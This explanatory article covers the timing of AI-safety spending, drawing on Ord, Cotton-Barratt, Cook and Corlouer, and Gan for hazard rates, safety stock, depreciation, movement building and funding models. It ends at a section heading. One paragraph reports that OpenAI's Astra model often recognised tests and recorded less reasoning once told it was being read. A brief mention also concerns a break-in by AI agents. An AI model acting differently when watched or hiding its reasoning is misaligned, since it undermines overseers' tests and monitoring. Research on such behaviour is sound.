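# When to spend on reducing AI risk: the case for early and for late spending

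## The choice between spending now and spending later

Spending on AI risk is the use of money, work and computing power to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. It supports tests and monitoring, work on laws and policy, recruitment into the field, and research into making AI systems do what their developers intend. Anyone with a limited budget has to decide when to spend it as well as what to spend it on. Early spending can build knowledge and train people before the danger arrives. Late spending can go to problems that people understand better by then, and money invested in the meantime usually grows. The philosopher Toby Ord set out much of the question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group that studied how to choose between causes, and economists have since built models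 of it.

A philanthropic funder holds capital and decides how much of it to give away each year. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) expressed this choice as a yearly percentage of capital and estimated that funders concerned with AI were then spending at most 3 percent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) A funder who gives away only the interest can keep giving forever, but one who expects the danger within ten years has little reason to hold capital beyond that, unless money still has uses afterwards. In the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, all donors decide together once a decade, and leftover money still has value after AGI arrives. That value is enough to stop the donors from spending everything beforehand.

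The sums at stake have grown. By the time Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in 2026, its seven co-founders had promised to give away 80 percent of their shares. The promised shares were worth about $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That money is for charity in general, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a grant of $36 million. The co-founders' pledge is about 3,000 times as large.

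Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP every year was justified in most of the scenarios he modelled, even with no weight on the welfare of future generations. A government that adopted this figure would still have to decide whether to spend the same share every year or concentrate the money in some years.

AI laboratories mainly allocate computing power, or compute, meaning their chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a laboratory that puts 50 percent of its compute into making models more capable, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research. Any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two uses. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged to devote 20 percent of the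 compute it had secured by then to safety research over four years. Such a pledge fixes an amount at the start, which becomes a smaller share as the laboratory's compute grows. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fifth of what a laboratory has today is little more than 1 percent of what it will have in two years.

### How danger adds up

Some of the years in which a spender could use a budget are more dangerous than others. The usual measure of danger at a given moment is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Actuaries use the same quantity for the risk of death at a given age. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the period is *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is about 2.718.

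Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third:

| Year | Hazard rate | Cumulative hazard | Chance of no catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 93.2% |

The chance of surviving all three years depends only on the total of the three rates, so it would still be 93.2 percent if they came in the opposite order. A spender who wants to raise that chance should therefore look for the measure that reduces the total most. Halving the hazard in year 1 takes 0.005 off the total and raises the chance of survival to 93.7 percent, while halving it in year 3 takes off 0.02 and raises the chance to 95.1 percent.

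Different dangers have different shapes over time. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* contrasts asteroids, whose risk is spread roughly evenly over the years, with climate change, whose effects are probably moderate in the near term and potentially large later. For AI the curve may be very steep. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a companion paper, follows an 18-month stretch that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at nearly everything. In Gan's scenario the hazard rate goes from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. (A rate above 1 is no mistake. A steady 1.20 a month means about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within one month.)

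Gan took the 75 percent overall chance of catastrophe from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and chose the steepness of the curve for illustration. Gan also notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower medians, of 5 to 10 percent. Still, the scenario shows how unequal the periods could be if danger rises quickly with capability. In practice, nobody knows the hazard rates in advance. People deciding when to spend have, at best, a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date at which AI becomes able to cause catastrophe.

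### Protection that stops and protection that lasts

A night guard protects a warehouse only while the owner pays him, so last year's wages do nothing to protect this year's stock. A vaccine recipe remains useful after a laboratory has worked it out. Each dose still costs something, but nobody has to pay for the discovery again.

Safety spending can provide a flow or build a stock. Safety flow is spending that lowers risk only in the period when it occurs. Monitoring AI systems already in use and staffing a team to respond when something goes wrong are mostly flow. Safety stock is accumulated knowledge and skill that lowers risk in every later period until it goes out of date. It includes training methods that make models less likely to deceive their users, and the skills of trained researchers.

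Many activities both reduce risk now and help later. Running a safety test on one model protects against that model, and the test's design can be reused on the next. An incident team can write up what it learned for later use. Gan allows for this in the scenario by assuming that half of a laboratory's normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated research compute and can come from work such as studying models it has already released. Anyone classifying a budget should therefore ask how much of each item's effect would last if the funding ended tomorrow.

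Gan defines the stock of safety knowledge, *S*, so that the hazard rate at any date equals the rate without safety knowledge multiplied by *e*^(−*S*). Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard, and halves it at every later date as well if the knowledge keeps its value. In the three-year example, a method found at the start of year 1 that halved the hazard throughout would take 0.035 off the total, more than any single year's guard could. Gan's scenario assumes that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. That figure is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units.

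The safety stock also loses usefulness over time, and the yearly rate of loss is called depreciation. At 20 percent a year, about half the stock is left after three years. A vaccine recipe, for example, works less well once the virus mutates. AI safety work usually depreciates because the models change. Rodriguez gives a recent example in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Testers of OpenAI's Astra model found that around half the time it could tell that it was in a test, which makes good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning once testers told it that someone was reading. Developers had relied on both behavioural tests and reading the model's reasoning, and the money spent refining these checks now buys less protection than it did.

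Gan ties this loss to progress in AI, whereas the definition above ties it to calendar time. In one variant of Gan's model, half of what a laboratory learns on the earliest AI model still works on the last one. Over the 18 months of full-speed development, that is a loss of roughly 37 percent a year. If development took ten years, the same loss would be about 7 percent a year. So how quickly safety knowledge goes out of date may depend heavily on how fast the models change.

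### Spreading a budget, and letting it grow

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of spending on the same problem, or in the same year, achieves less than the last, because the best-qualified people and the most promising projects get money first. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that goes from using 5 percent of its compute for safety to using all of it, a twentyfold increase, learns only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumed a curve in which the half of learning that needs dedicated compute grows with the square root of the share used for safety, so the multiple is 0.5 + 0.5 × √20. The true curve could be flatter or steeper, but any curve of this general shape counts against spending a whole budget in a single year, whether the first or the last.

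Ord put the return on invested money at a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades (doubling takes twenty years at about 3.5 percent and thirty at about 2.3 percent). At 3 percent, waiting five years buys only about 16 percent more. Many funders of AI safety, however, do not hold an ordinary portfolio. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the largest have much of their wealth tied to AI companies, and asks what would happen if the value of those companies fell by, say, 80 percent. One commenter on Chen's list wondered whether this would matter much, since money for AI safety might also be worth far less in that case.

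### Storing money and storing labour

Ord wrote about when to use labour, while Cook and Corlouer wrote about when to spend capital, and advice about one does not automatically apply to the other. A foundation can "wait and invest" by leaving its money where it is, but a researcher cannot save a year of her labour for later. If she works on something else in 2027, she cannot add that year to 2032.

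A person can turn a year of labour into something that lasts by earning money to invest, studying, or teaching and recruiting others. Ord discusses all of these, and he thought it obvious that nobody should hoard research labour until the last possible year, partly because some research steps have to be done in order. The nearest thing to stored labour is career capital, the skills and standing that make a person's later work count for more. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, urges listeners who have been building it to move into AI safety at once, because 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference.

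Turning money back into labour also has limits. A funder who waits ten years can hire only the people who know the field by then. If few do, extra money will mostly raise their pay or go to weaker projects, so a plan to save depends on somebody else training the people the money will later employ. Spending well also takes time. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told WFTV that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some donors cannot spend early even if they want to. Many Anthropic employees, for example, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring after the listing.

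Compute is more like labour than money, because chips left idle in March can't do double work in April. But a laboratory's supply of compute keeps growing without any saving, and in Gan's scenario a steady 5 percent share for safety provides twice as much compute after six months. A laboratory that postpones safety work therefore loses those months of work but can still expect to have more compute for it later.

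### Four answers

Few people would spend everything at one date, and according to the EA Forum page the best strategy is probably a mixture. People disagree about what should come first and how much to keep back. Ord would build general capacity and set the direction of the effort early, and leave most research on specific dangers until they are closer. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for doing more of the specific research soon, because the danger might come early, and then only people working now could deal with it. Supporters of patient philanthropy would invest charitable money now to give more later. The newest of the four views is that spenders should hold resources until AI systems can do much of the safety research, in what Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, call "a world with abundant cognition".

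## Build capacity and set direction first, do specific research later

People can lower the chance of a catastrophe by working on a particular danger, for instance by studying one way of making AI systems do what their operators want. They can also make the whole effort bigger or better aimed by recruiting people, raising money or finding out which dangers deserve the most attention. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls the first kind of work object-level and the second meta-level. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) In 2014 he recommended more meta-level work over the following decade, and more research on specific dangers in the decades after that.

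He argued that nearsightedness makes labour worth more when it comes late, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth make some labour worth more when it comes early. He described all five without a model and thought somebody might learn a lot by putting numbers on them.

### Nearsightedness

Ord imagines a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make it safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more. Mainstream AI researchers may have been about to solve her problem anyway, or work on regulating AI research may have been a better use of the decade. Ord writes that nobody can blame her for not knowing the future, but that she left herself more exposed to bad luck than she had to, because she could have done the work later with a better idea of what was most important.

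He calls the general problem nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less we know about its form, its likelihood and the best ways to address it. So, other things being equal, an hour of work on it is worth more the later the work is done.

He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. An early researcher might work on the wrong risk, or on the right one in the wrong way. Others might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier.

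He didn't derive the figure, but we can work out the odds it requires. If each of the four possibilities independently has an even chance of making her work worthless, the work keeps its value with probability (1/2)⁴, about 6 percent. If each has a one-in-four chance, the probability is (3/4)⁴, about 32 percent. A loss of nine tenths therefore requires fairly pessimistic odds on all four, or very pessimistic odds on one or two.

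In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord described a case with a much smaller penalty. He supposed a 50 percent chance that AI systems later do more than a hundred times as much work on a strategic question, and a 50 percent chance that hardly any extra work is done. Work done now loses almost all its value in the first case and none in the second, so its expected value falls by about half. The same reasoning applies to human successors. If there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will do a piece of work later, the prospect of help can't cut the value of doing it now by more than half.

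### Course setting, self-improvement and growth

Course setting is work that changes the direction of a larger effort. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists on one existential risk when it should train people who can work on many. If the community trains 50 specialists a year and half of them should have trained as generalists, pointing this out ten years sooner redirects 250 more careers for the same amount of analysis. Ord counted his own essay as course setting.

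Self-improvement, in Ord's sense, is labour that lastingly raises what a person or organisation can do and needs little upkeep. The term doesn't refer here to AI that improves itself. A student who will eventually get a degree should get it early, so that she has more years to use it. Learning to manage time better, gaining political influence and making an organisation more efficient also count. He thought it particularly important for an organisation or movement to reduce the risk that it collapses or blocks its own future growth.

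Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Investing money is the simplest case. A fundraising campaign can grow faster than an investment, though probably only until it has used up a good part of the easy opportunities. His main example is movement building, the part of field-building in which people persuade others to give time or money to a common cause. Some recruits go on to recruit others, so the numbers can grow by double-digit percentages a year until the most easily persuaded people have joined, and then growth flattens out. He thought one extra hour of early movement building "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of labour later.

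He didn't recommend growing as fast as possible. A movement that grows too quickly can fill up with noise, drift from its core values or become more likely to fall apart, so its members have to weigh these dangers against the benefit of growing sooner.

Growth that soon levels off is closer to self-improvement. Ord describes an organisation that goes from raising $10,000 a year to raising $1 million a year and then stays there. It raises an extra $990,000 in each remaining year, which adds up steadily but doesn't compound.

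### Serial depth

Some research may have to be done in sequence, with each result depending on the one before, just as builders can't put up the fortieth floor of a skyscraper before the thirty-ninth, however many of them there are. Serial depth is the number of steps in the sequence. If avoiding a danger takes a long chain of new and difficult research, the work has to start early, because many researchers hired at the end would mostly get in each other's way. Ord points to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

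Of the four effects that favour early labour, serial depth is the only one that directly favours early research on specific dangers, and Ord was least certain of it. The business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most. If a danger is decades away, a sequence of work that short is no reason to start now. He also couldn't say how the benefit of starting early compared with the downside of working on the wrong problem.

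### Resources that can go anywhere

On this argument, early labour does best when it produces something that people can use on whichever danger turns out to matter. Ord calls such things general-purpose resources and lists political influence, advocates for the cause, money and earning potential. Nearsightedness does little to reduce their value. Suppose a funder sees ten lines of research and knows that only one will matter in the end, but can't tell which. If she spreads a hundred hours of research evenly, ten hours go to the one that matters. If she instead spends the hundred hours raising money that later buys a hundred hours of research, all of them can go to the line that matters, provided she knows by then which one it is.

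Some of these resources are less general than they look. Money can move from one problem to another in a day, but a researcher who has spent six years on one method may need two more to switch. Influence can be useful against many dangers, but it can fade. An adviser's good contacts in today's government, for example, may not last through two elections. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026, Ord writes that by 2035 there will be another US president, and there could well be different leading AI companies and core technologies. People who warned about AI may also have lost standing if years have passed without the upheaval they described. He therefore advises people who take seriously the chance that advanced AI arrives late to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

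### A hundred hours, spent two ways

Two people each have 100 hours to spend now. One does specific research, and the other recruits people who will do research later. Take as the unit an hour of specific research done late, when researchers can see the danger clearly. Ord's guesses then give the following values:

| Use of 100 hours now | Guess applied | Worth in hours of late research |
|---|---|---|
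| Specific research | less than a tenth of its later value | under 10 |
| Recruiting, on his cautious figure | ten times as much value | 1,000 |
| Recruiting, on his hopeful figure | a hundred later hours for each hour | 10,000 |

On the cautious figure, recruiting is more than 100 times better than research done now, if "ten times" means ten times the value of late research. Ord doesn't name the baseline. If he meant ten times the value of research done now, recruiting is only ten times better.

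He introduces the tenth and the ten as "quite plausible", so the exact ratio has little meaning. It is more useful for a spender to know that recruiting is the better choice when each hour of it brings in more hours of late research than an hour of early research is worth. If an hour of early research is worth half an hour of late research, an hour of recruiting has to bring in just over half an hour of late research. That should be easy for a good recruiter in a young field, but she could still fall short. Some recruits would have joined anyway, and some will leave before they do any research. Others will spend their time recruiting, which helps only if it eventually leads to research.

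The calculation also applies only to one person's hours. If a whole field follows the advice, many more researchers will work in the late years, and each additional one will contribute less. On a square-root curve like the one Gan assumed for part of safety research, ten times as many researchers make only about 3.2 times as much progress.

### Early research that pays in other ways

Ord added that some specific research has to come early. Specialists may need to study a risk to find out whether it is credible and which parts deserve attention, and nobody can set a direction well without knowing this. Early papers can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract many mainstream researchers later. And a movement that stays abstract for a long time will struggle to raise money or keep its members.

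Ord thought these cases fit his overall picture, because the research is justified by its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. This is a fair reply, but it makes his advice harder to use. The nine-tenths penalty applies to what a study finds out about the danger. The same study may also bring three students into the field, and on Ord's own figures they could be worth far more than the findings. A funder who rejects every proposal for specific research as too early would turn down some of the best field-building on offer. She has to ask whether each project would be worth the money even if its findings turned out to be useless.

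### What happens when the time runs short

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among those respondents who were on a list of the top 100 AI researchers, it was 2050. From these he concluded that there were something like 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, which was long enough for severe nearsightedness and for large gains from growth. (A median leaves an even chance of an earlier date, and Cotton-Barratt's case for early research starts from there.)

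Growth depends most heavily on the length of that span, because it compounds. Ord didn't explain his tenfold and hundredfold figures, but ordinary compound growth produces numbers close to both:

| Years before the danger | Multiple at 10% a year | Multiple at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 28 | 591 |
| 25 | 11 | 95 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Over 25 years, growth of 10 percent a year multiplies the original labour by 11, and growth of 20 percent multiplies it by 95. Over five years, the multiples are only 1.6 and 2.5. Even these are too high, because a recruit who needs three years of training has only two left to work. A young field can grow faster than 20 percent a year for a while, and one that does could still multiply several times in five years. Applying the tenfold figure to a short span therefore requires checking how fast the field is actually growing.

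Self-improvement loses value more gradually. Suppose a student does no other useful work during a four-year degree. With 30 years to go, she has 26 years left to use the degree, and it makes up for the lost time if it raises her yearly output by about 15 percent. With 12 years to go, it has to raise her output by half, and with six years to go, it has to triple her output. A three-month course still makes sense in all three cases.

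Course setting has kept more of its value than either. Less time remains to benefit from a better direction, but far more money and many more people are now involved than in 2014, so there is more to redirect. It also works quickly, since a foundation can change what it funds within months, while training researchers takes years.

The main reason for putting off specific research is nearsightedness, which shrinks as the danger gets closer. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within three years can study systems that probably resemble it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* that work aimed at an early arrival is easier to target because less will have changed by then. He also expects such work to transfer pretty well if AI arrives later, and expects work aimed at a late arrival to transfer less well if AI arrives early. If he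 is right about the transfer, the penalty on early research is much smaller now than the one Ord guessed at in 2014.

Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another, becomes a stronger reason to start as the time left shrinks. If a safety method needs five such steps of two years each, researchers with 30 years to go could wait 20 years before beginning. With 12 years to go they have to begin within two, and with six they can finish only three of the steps. The chains Ord had seen in business took a couple of years, which is a small part of a 30-year wait but a large part of a five-year one.

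So when the span is short, the same five effects favour specific research much more strongly than they did in 2014, though course setting should still come early. Ord's essay allowed for this. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work. The decade he set aside for more meta-level work ended in 2024, so anyone who cites the essay now to justify postponing research has to explain why the schedule should start again.

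### Ord's later view

Ord now expects AI slightly sooner than the 2014 survey suggested. In *Broad Timelines* his median date is 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years and a 10 percent chance of taking more than a century.

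With a timeline that wide, slow projects keep most of their value. Ord gives the example of a book, which needs about five years to go from first plan to real influence on the world, so it has a 1-in-5 chance of coming too late and keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. In general, if *p* is the chance that AI arrives first and the slow project would otherwise be *m* times as good as the best quick one, the slow project is the better choice when *m* × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1. When *p* is 20 percent, it has to be more than 1.25 times as good, and when *p* is 50 percent, more than twice as good. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his interview with Ord for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) reports Ord as saying that losing 20 or even 50 percent matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

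Ord has large multiples in mind because he has seen some. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But reaching that number took 17 years, five years longer than the time between *Broad Timelines* and his median date for transformative AI. His example is also an organisation that succeeded, and a funder choosing among new ones has to allow for those that will fail.

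Ord has also changed how he groups projects. In 2014 he contrasted specific research with work that builds capacity. In 2026 he contrasts projects that take five years or more to produce results with quicker ones, and he counts foundational research among the slow ones, along with PhDs, new organisations and new fields. Starting work on a fundamentally new way to make AI safe would have looked premature by his 2014 standard, but it is now the kind of work he thinks the field probably underrates.

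He has also changed how he treats the people who will join the field later. In 2014 he counted their arrival as a reason to wait, since they might do the work anyway. In *Broad Timelines* he expects safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work more valuable now. In some cases, he writes, this matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late. Both arguments assume that the field will grow, but they differ on what the newcomers will do. Early work is redundant if newcomers would do the same work anyway, but it is worth more than the same hours spent later in a crowded field if they build on it or if the danger arrives before they do.

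If direct work now is worth *n* times its ordinary value because so few people are doing it, a slow project is better than a quick one only if *m* × (1 − *p*) exceeds *n*. With *p* at 20 percent and *n* at 2, the slow project has to be more than 2.5 times as good as the quick one. Ord doesn't estimate *n*. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

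According to Wiblin, Ord answers objections like Greenblatt's by granting that work aimed at an early arrival of AI has special advantages, but he rejects the advice that everyone should do it. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep at it, and that someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He wants individuals to specialise so that the field as a whole covers every plausible arrival date. A funder can use this to judge applicants, but she still has to decide how much of her budget to set aside for slow projects, and Ord gives no figure for that.

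## Spend early because the danger may come soon

Ord's advice to build capacity first assumes that there will be years left to use it. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who discussed the question with Ord, pointed out in 2015 that nobody can count on having those years. He therefore argued for doing more specific research soon. He also thought the field should aim some of that research at the case where the danger comes early, even if that is unlikely.

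### A problem of unknown difficulty

His argument starts from how little anyone knows about the size of the problem. Suppose a safety problem could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000 researcher-years to solve. One way to express that ignorance is to give each tenfold range the same chance, so the problem has a one-in-six chance of taking between 10 and 100 researcher-years, the same chance of taking between 100 and 1,000, and so on.

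Raising the total work from 10 to 100 researcher-years adds 16.7 percentage points to the chance of success. Adding the next 16.7 points takes another 900 researcher-years. So the chance rises with the logarithm of the total work, and each extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work done by the time people need the answer. In this example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.07 percentage points if the total is 100 and about 0.007 if it is 1,000.

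The value of an extra unit of work on a problem depends much less on how wide the range of possible difficulty is than on the total work. Other things being equal, the extra unit is worth half as much if the range spans six orders of magnitude instead of three, whereas a tenfold difference in total work changes its value tenfold.

Because *x* includes future work, the value of work done today depends on when the danger comes. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's work matters more. Today's researchers will be a small part of a much larger effort if it comes late.

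### Soon against later

Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. L is the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. For either problem, X:

- *v*(X) is the expected value of a little extra work on it now, measured by its chance of averting a catastrophe.
- *p*(X) is the probability that people will face it.
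- *n*(X) is how relevant work done now will turn out to be, compared with work done just before AI arrives. Nearsightedness lowers it.
- *r*(X) is the total work, weighted by relevance, that people will have done on it if it is the one they face.

The comparison is then

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

L is the numerator of the last ratio because extra work is worth more where the total is smaller. He asked his colleagues to estimate the terms. The fourth term in the table, *h*, is the work already done on each problem. He used *h* in another model.

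| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L), chance of facing the problem | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(S)/*n*(L), relevance of work done now | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S), total work by the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(L)/*h*(S), work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. AI was about a fifth as likely to come soon as later, but the early problem would get only a tenth of the work, so an extra hour on it was worth about three times as much as an extra hour on the later one.

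The estimates came from five to eight people at one institute, and only the probability estimates followed a discussion. Taking the lowest estimate for every term gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's numbers to another's could reverse the answer. His firmest conclusion was that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, so a very good opportunity in either often beats a typical one in the other.

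The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of extra work were instead inversely proportional to the square root of the total, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2 and the ratio to 1.04, nearly a tie. However, *r* is itself uncertain, and Cotton-Barratt noted that the value of extra work depends on the average of 1/*r*. Suppose the total could be either 10 or 1,000 researcher-years, with equal chances. The average is 505, but extra work is worth as much as if the total were about 20. Most of the expected value of extra work therefore comes from futures in which hardly anyone works on the problem.

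He also asked whether people would strike the right balance without any calculation. People like close, concrete problems, which could draw too many researchers to the early case. But they also hate to look silly, and if AI has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99 percent chance of seeming to have wasted them. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger, so the early case would get too little work. But he saw a danger in correcting for this, because a movement that sounded certain of early AI could lose its audience when AI failed to arrive, and then find it harder to get attention for the later danger.

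### When early work brings in more work

The calculation above assumes that an hour of research doesn't affect how much research other people do. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes the opposite, that all growth in a field comes from the work already in it. In that model, adding 1 percent to the total work done so far on a problem keeps the total 1 percent higher than it would have been, however large it grows.

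With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1 percent higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is in ten years or fifty. The length of the wait drops out. What matters is how large a share of the existing work one extra hour represents, and that is proportional to 1/*h*. So

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

In the growth model, work on the later problem is about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the model's assumptions favored the later problem too much, because they let the field grow exponentially until the deadline without leveling off. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. He also concluded from the growth model that work on the later problem is useful mainly for attracting more people and attention, and that those who do it should plan accordingly, which is close to Ord's advice.

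Both of Cotton-Barratt's models treat S and L as separate problems, so that work on one does nothing for the other. Greenblatt's comment on Forethought's *Broad Timelines* suggests that some of the value carries over. If half of the value of work aimed at early AI carries over to later dates, the growth model's ratio rises from 0.66 to 1.16, which favors early work. If a fifth of the value of work aimed at later AI also carries over to the early case, the ratio falls to about 1.02. Whether early or late work comes out ahead can therefore depend on how much value carries over.

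### The comparison with newer dates

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran until about 2035. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, so the ratio of the probability that it comes soon to the probability that it comes later is not far below 1. Cotton-Barratt used 0.22 and never calculated this case. If we round the ratio to 1, the direct model gives 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the growth model gives 1 × 3 = 3, so both favour work aimed at early AI.

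The other medians are just as old, though, and they have probably moved the other way. In 2015 his colleagues thought the later problem had received more work than the early one. Since then a large field has grown around the language models that companies sell, and most of its findings are relevant to AI that arrives soon. If the early problem has now received three times as much work as the later one, the growth model gives one third, even with equal probabilities.

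A recent essay on the blog Multiplier gives a newer version of the calculation. It starts with the share of important decisions about AI that will fall in each period, using figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation. It then multiplies each share by a guess at leverage, or how much one person's work can change the outcome in that period.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
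|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weights can change a career decision. In the essay's example, a master's degree takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes its holder 40 percent more effective until 2036. Before the weighting, a person who skips the degree works through periods containing 60 percent of the important decisions, while a person who takes it works through 45 percent at 1.4 times the effect, for a total of 63. After the weighting, the totals are 87 without the degree and 60 with it, so the degree is no longer worth taking. The leverage figures imply that work before 2029 is nine times as effective as work after 2036, but they come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the essay says they may be "totally wrong". Cotton-Barratt's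 median estimates for relevance and total work imply a factor of 15 between his two periods.

The most direct reply is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Cotton-Barratt treated averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever it would have happened. The note drops that assumption, because a world that avoids an AI takeover can still go badly. A few people are more likely to seize control of everything if AI research is fully automated in 2027, while authoritarian governments are more likely to shape what follows if that happens in 2045.

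Two separate sets of guesses put the value of the future 29 and 54 percent higher if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case for that to be the better choice. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once plausibly meet this condition. It doubts that funders do, because people would be scarcer than money if AI arrived in 2027, and too few could be trained in time to use tens of billions of dollars well. It therefore suggests that funders focus on scenarios nearer 2035. Forethought concedes that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 case higher.

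### Turning the dates into a yearly rate

A funder who accepts Cotton-Barratt's argument about which scenario deserves more attention still has to decide how much to spend this year. Cook and Corlouer built their 2022 model to calculate that amount. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and splits each year's spending between research and influence. Research includes safety knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is the funder's say over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or policy. Unspent money earns a return.

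The model has four main equations, in which a prime (′) marks the yearly rate of change:

- Money: *M*′ = *r*·*M* − *a* − *b*
- Research: *R*′ = *a*^*η* · *R*^*α* − *δ*·*R*
- Influence: *I*′ = *b*^*η* · *I*^*α* · *c* − *δ*·*I*
- Chance of success: *Q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l*·(*P* − *P*₀)))

Money *M* grows at rate *r* and falls by what the funder spends on research, *a*, and on influence, *b*. The exponent *η* is below 1, which produces diminishing returns. The exponent *α* sets whether a large existing stock makes new additions cheaper or dearer, *δ* is depreciation, and *c* is the amount of influence that a given level of spending buys as other people compete for it. All three Greek letters take separate values for research and influence. (The published influence equation has a sign error that would make influence grow by itself, but the half-life of 2.8 years in the text shows that they meant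 it to decay.)

*P* is preparedness, which combines research and influence. Each can partly make up for a lack of the other, but a funder who neglects one entirely does badly. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve with midpoint *P*₀ and steepness *l*. The best schedule has the highest average chance of success over all possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each date is. Later dates count less, by 2 percent a year, because some other disaster might come first.

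On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve, an extra unit of work is worth most when the total is smallest. The S-curve differs at the low end because the value of an extra unit of preparedness is proportional to *Q* × (1 − *Q*), where *Q* is the chance of success. This product is 0.09 when the chance is 10 percent and 0.25 when it is 50 percent. A funder who starts far from success therefore gains little from the first steps, which sometimes makes saving the better plan.

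### The guesses behind the rates

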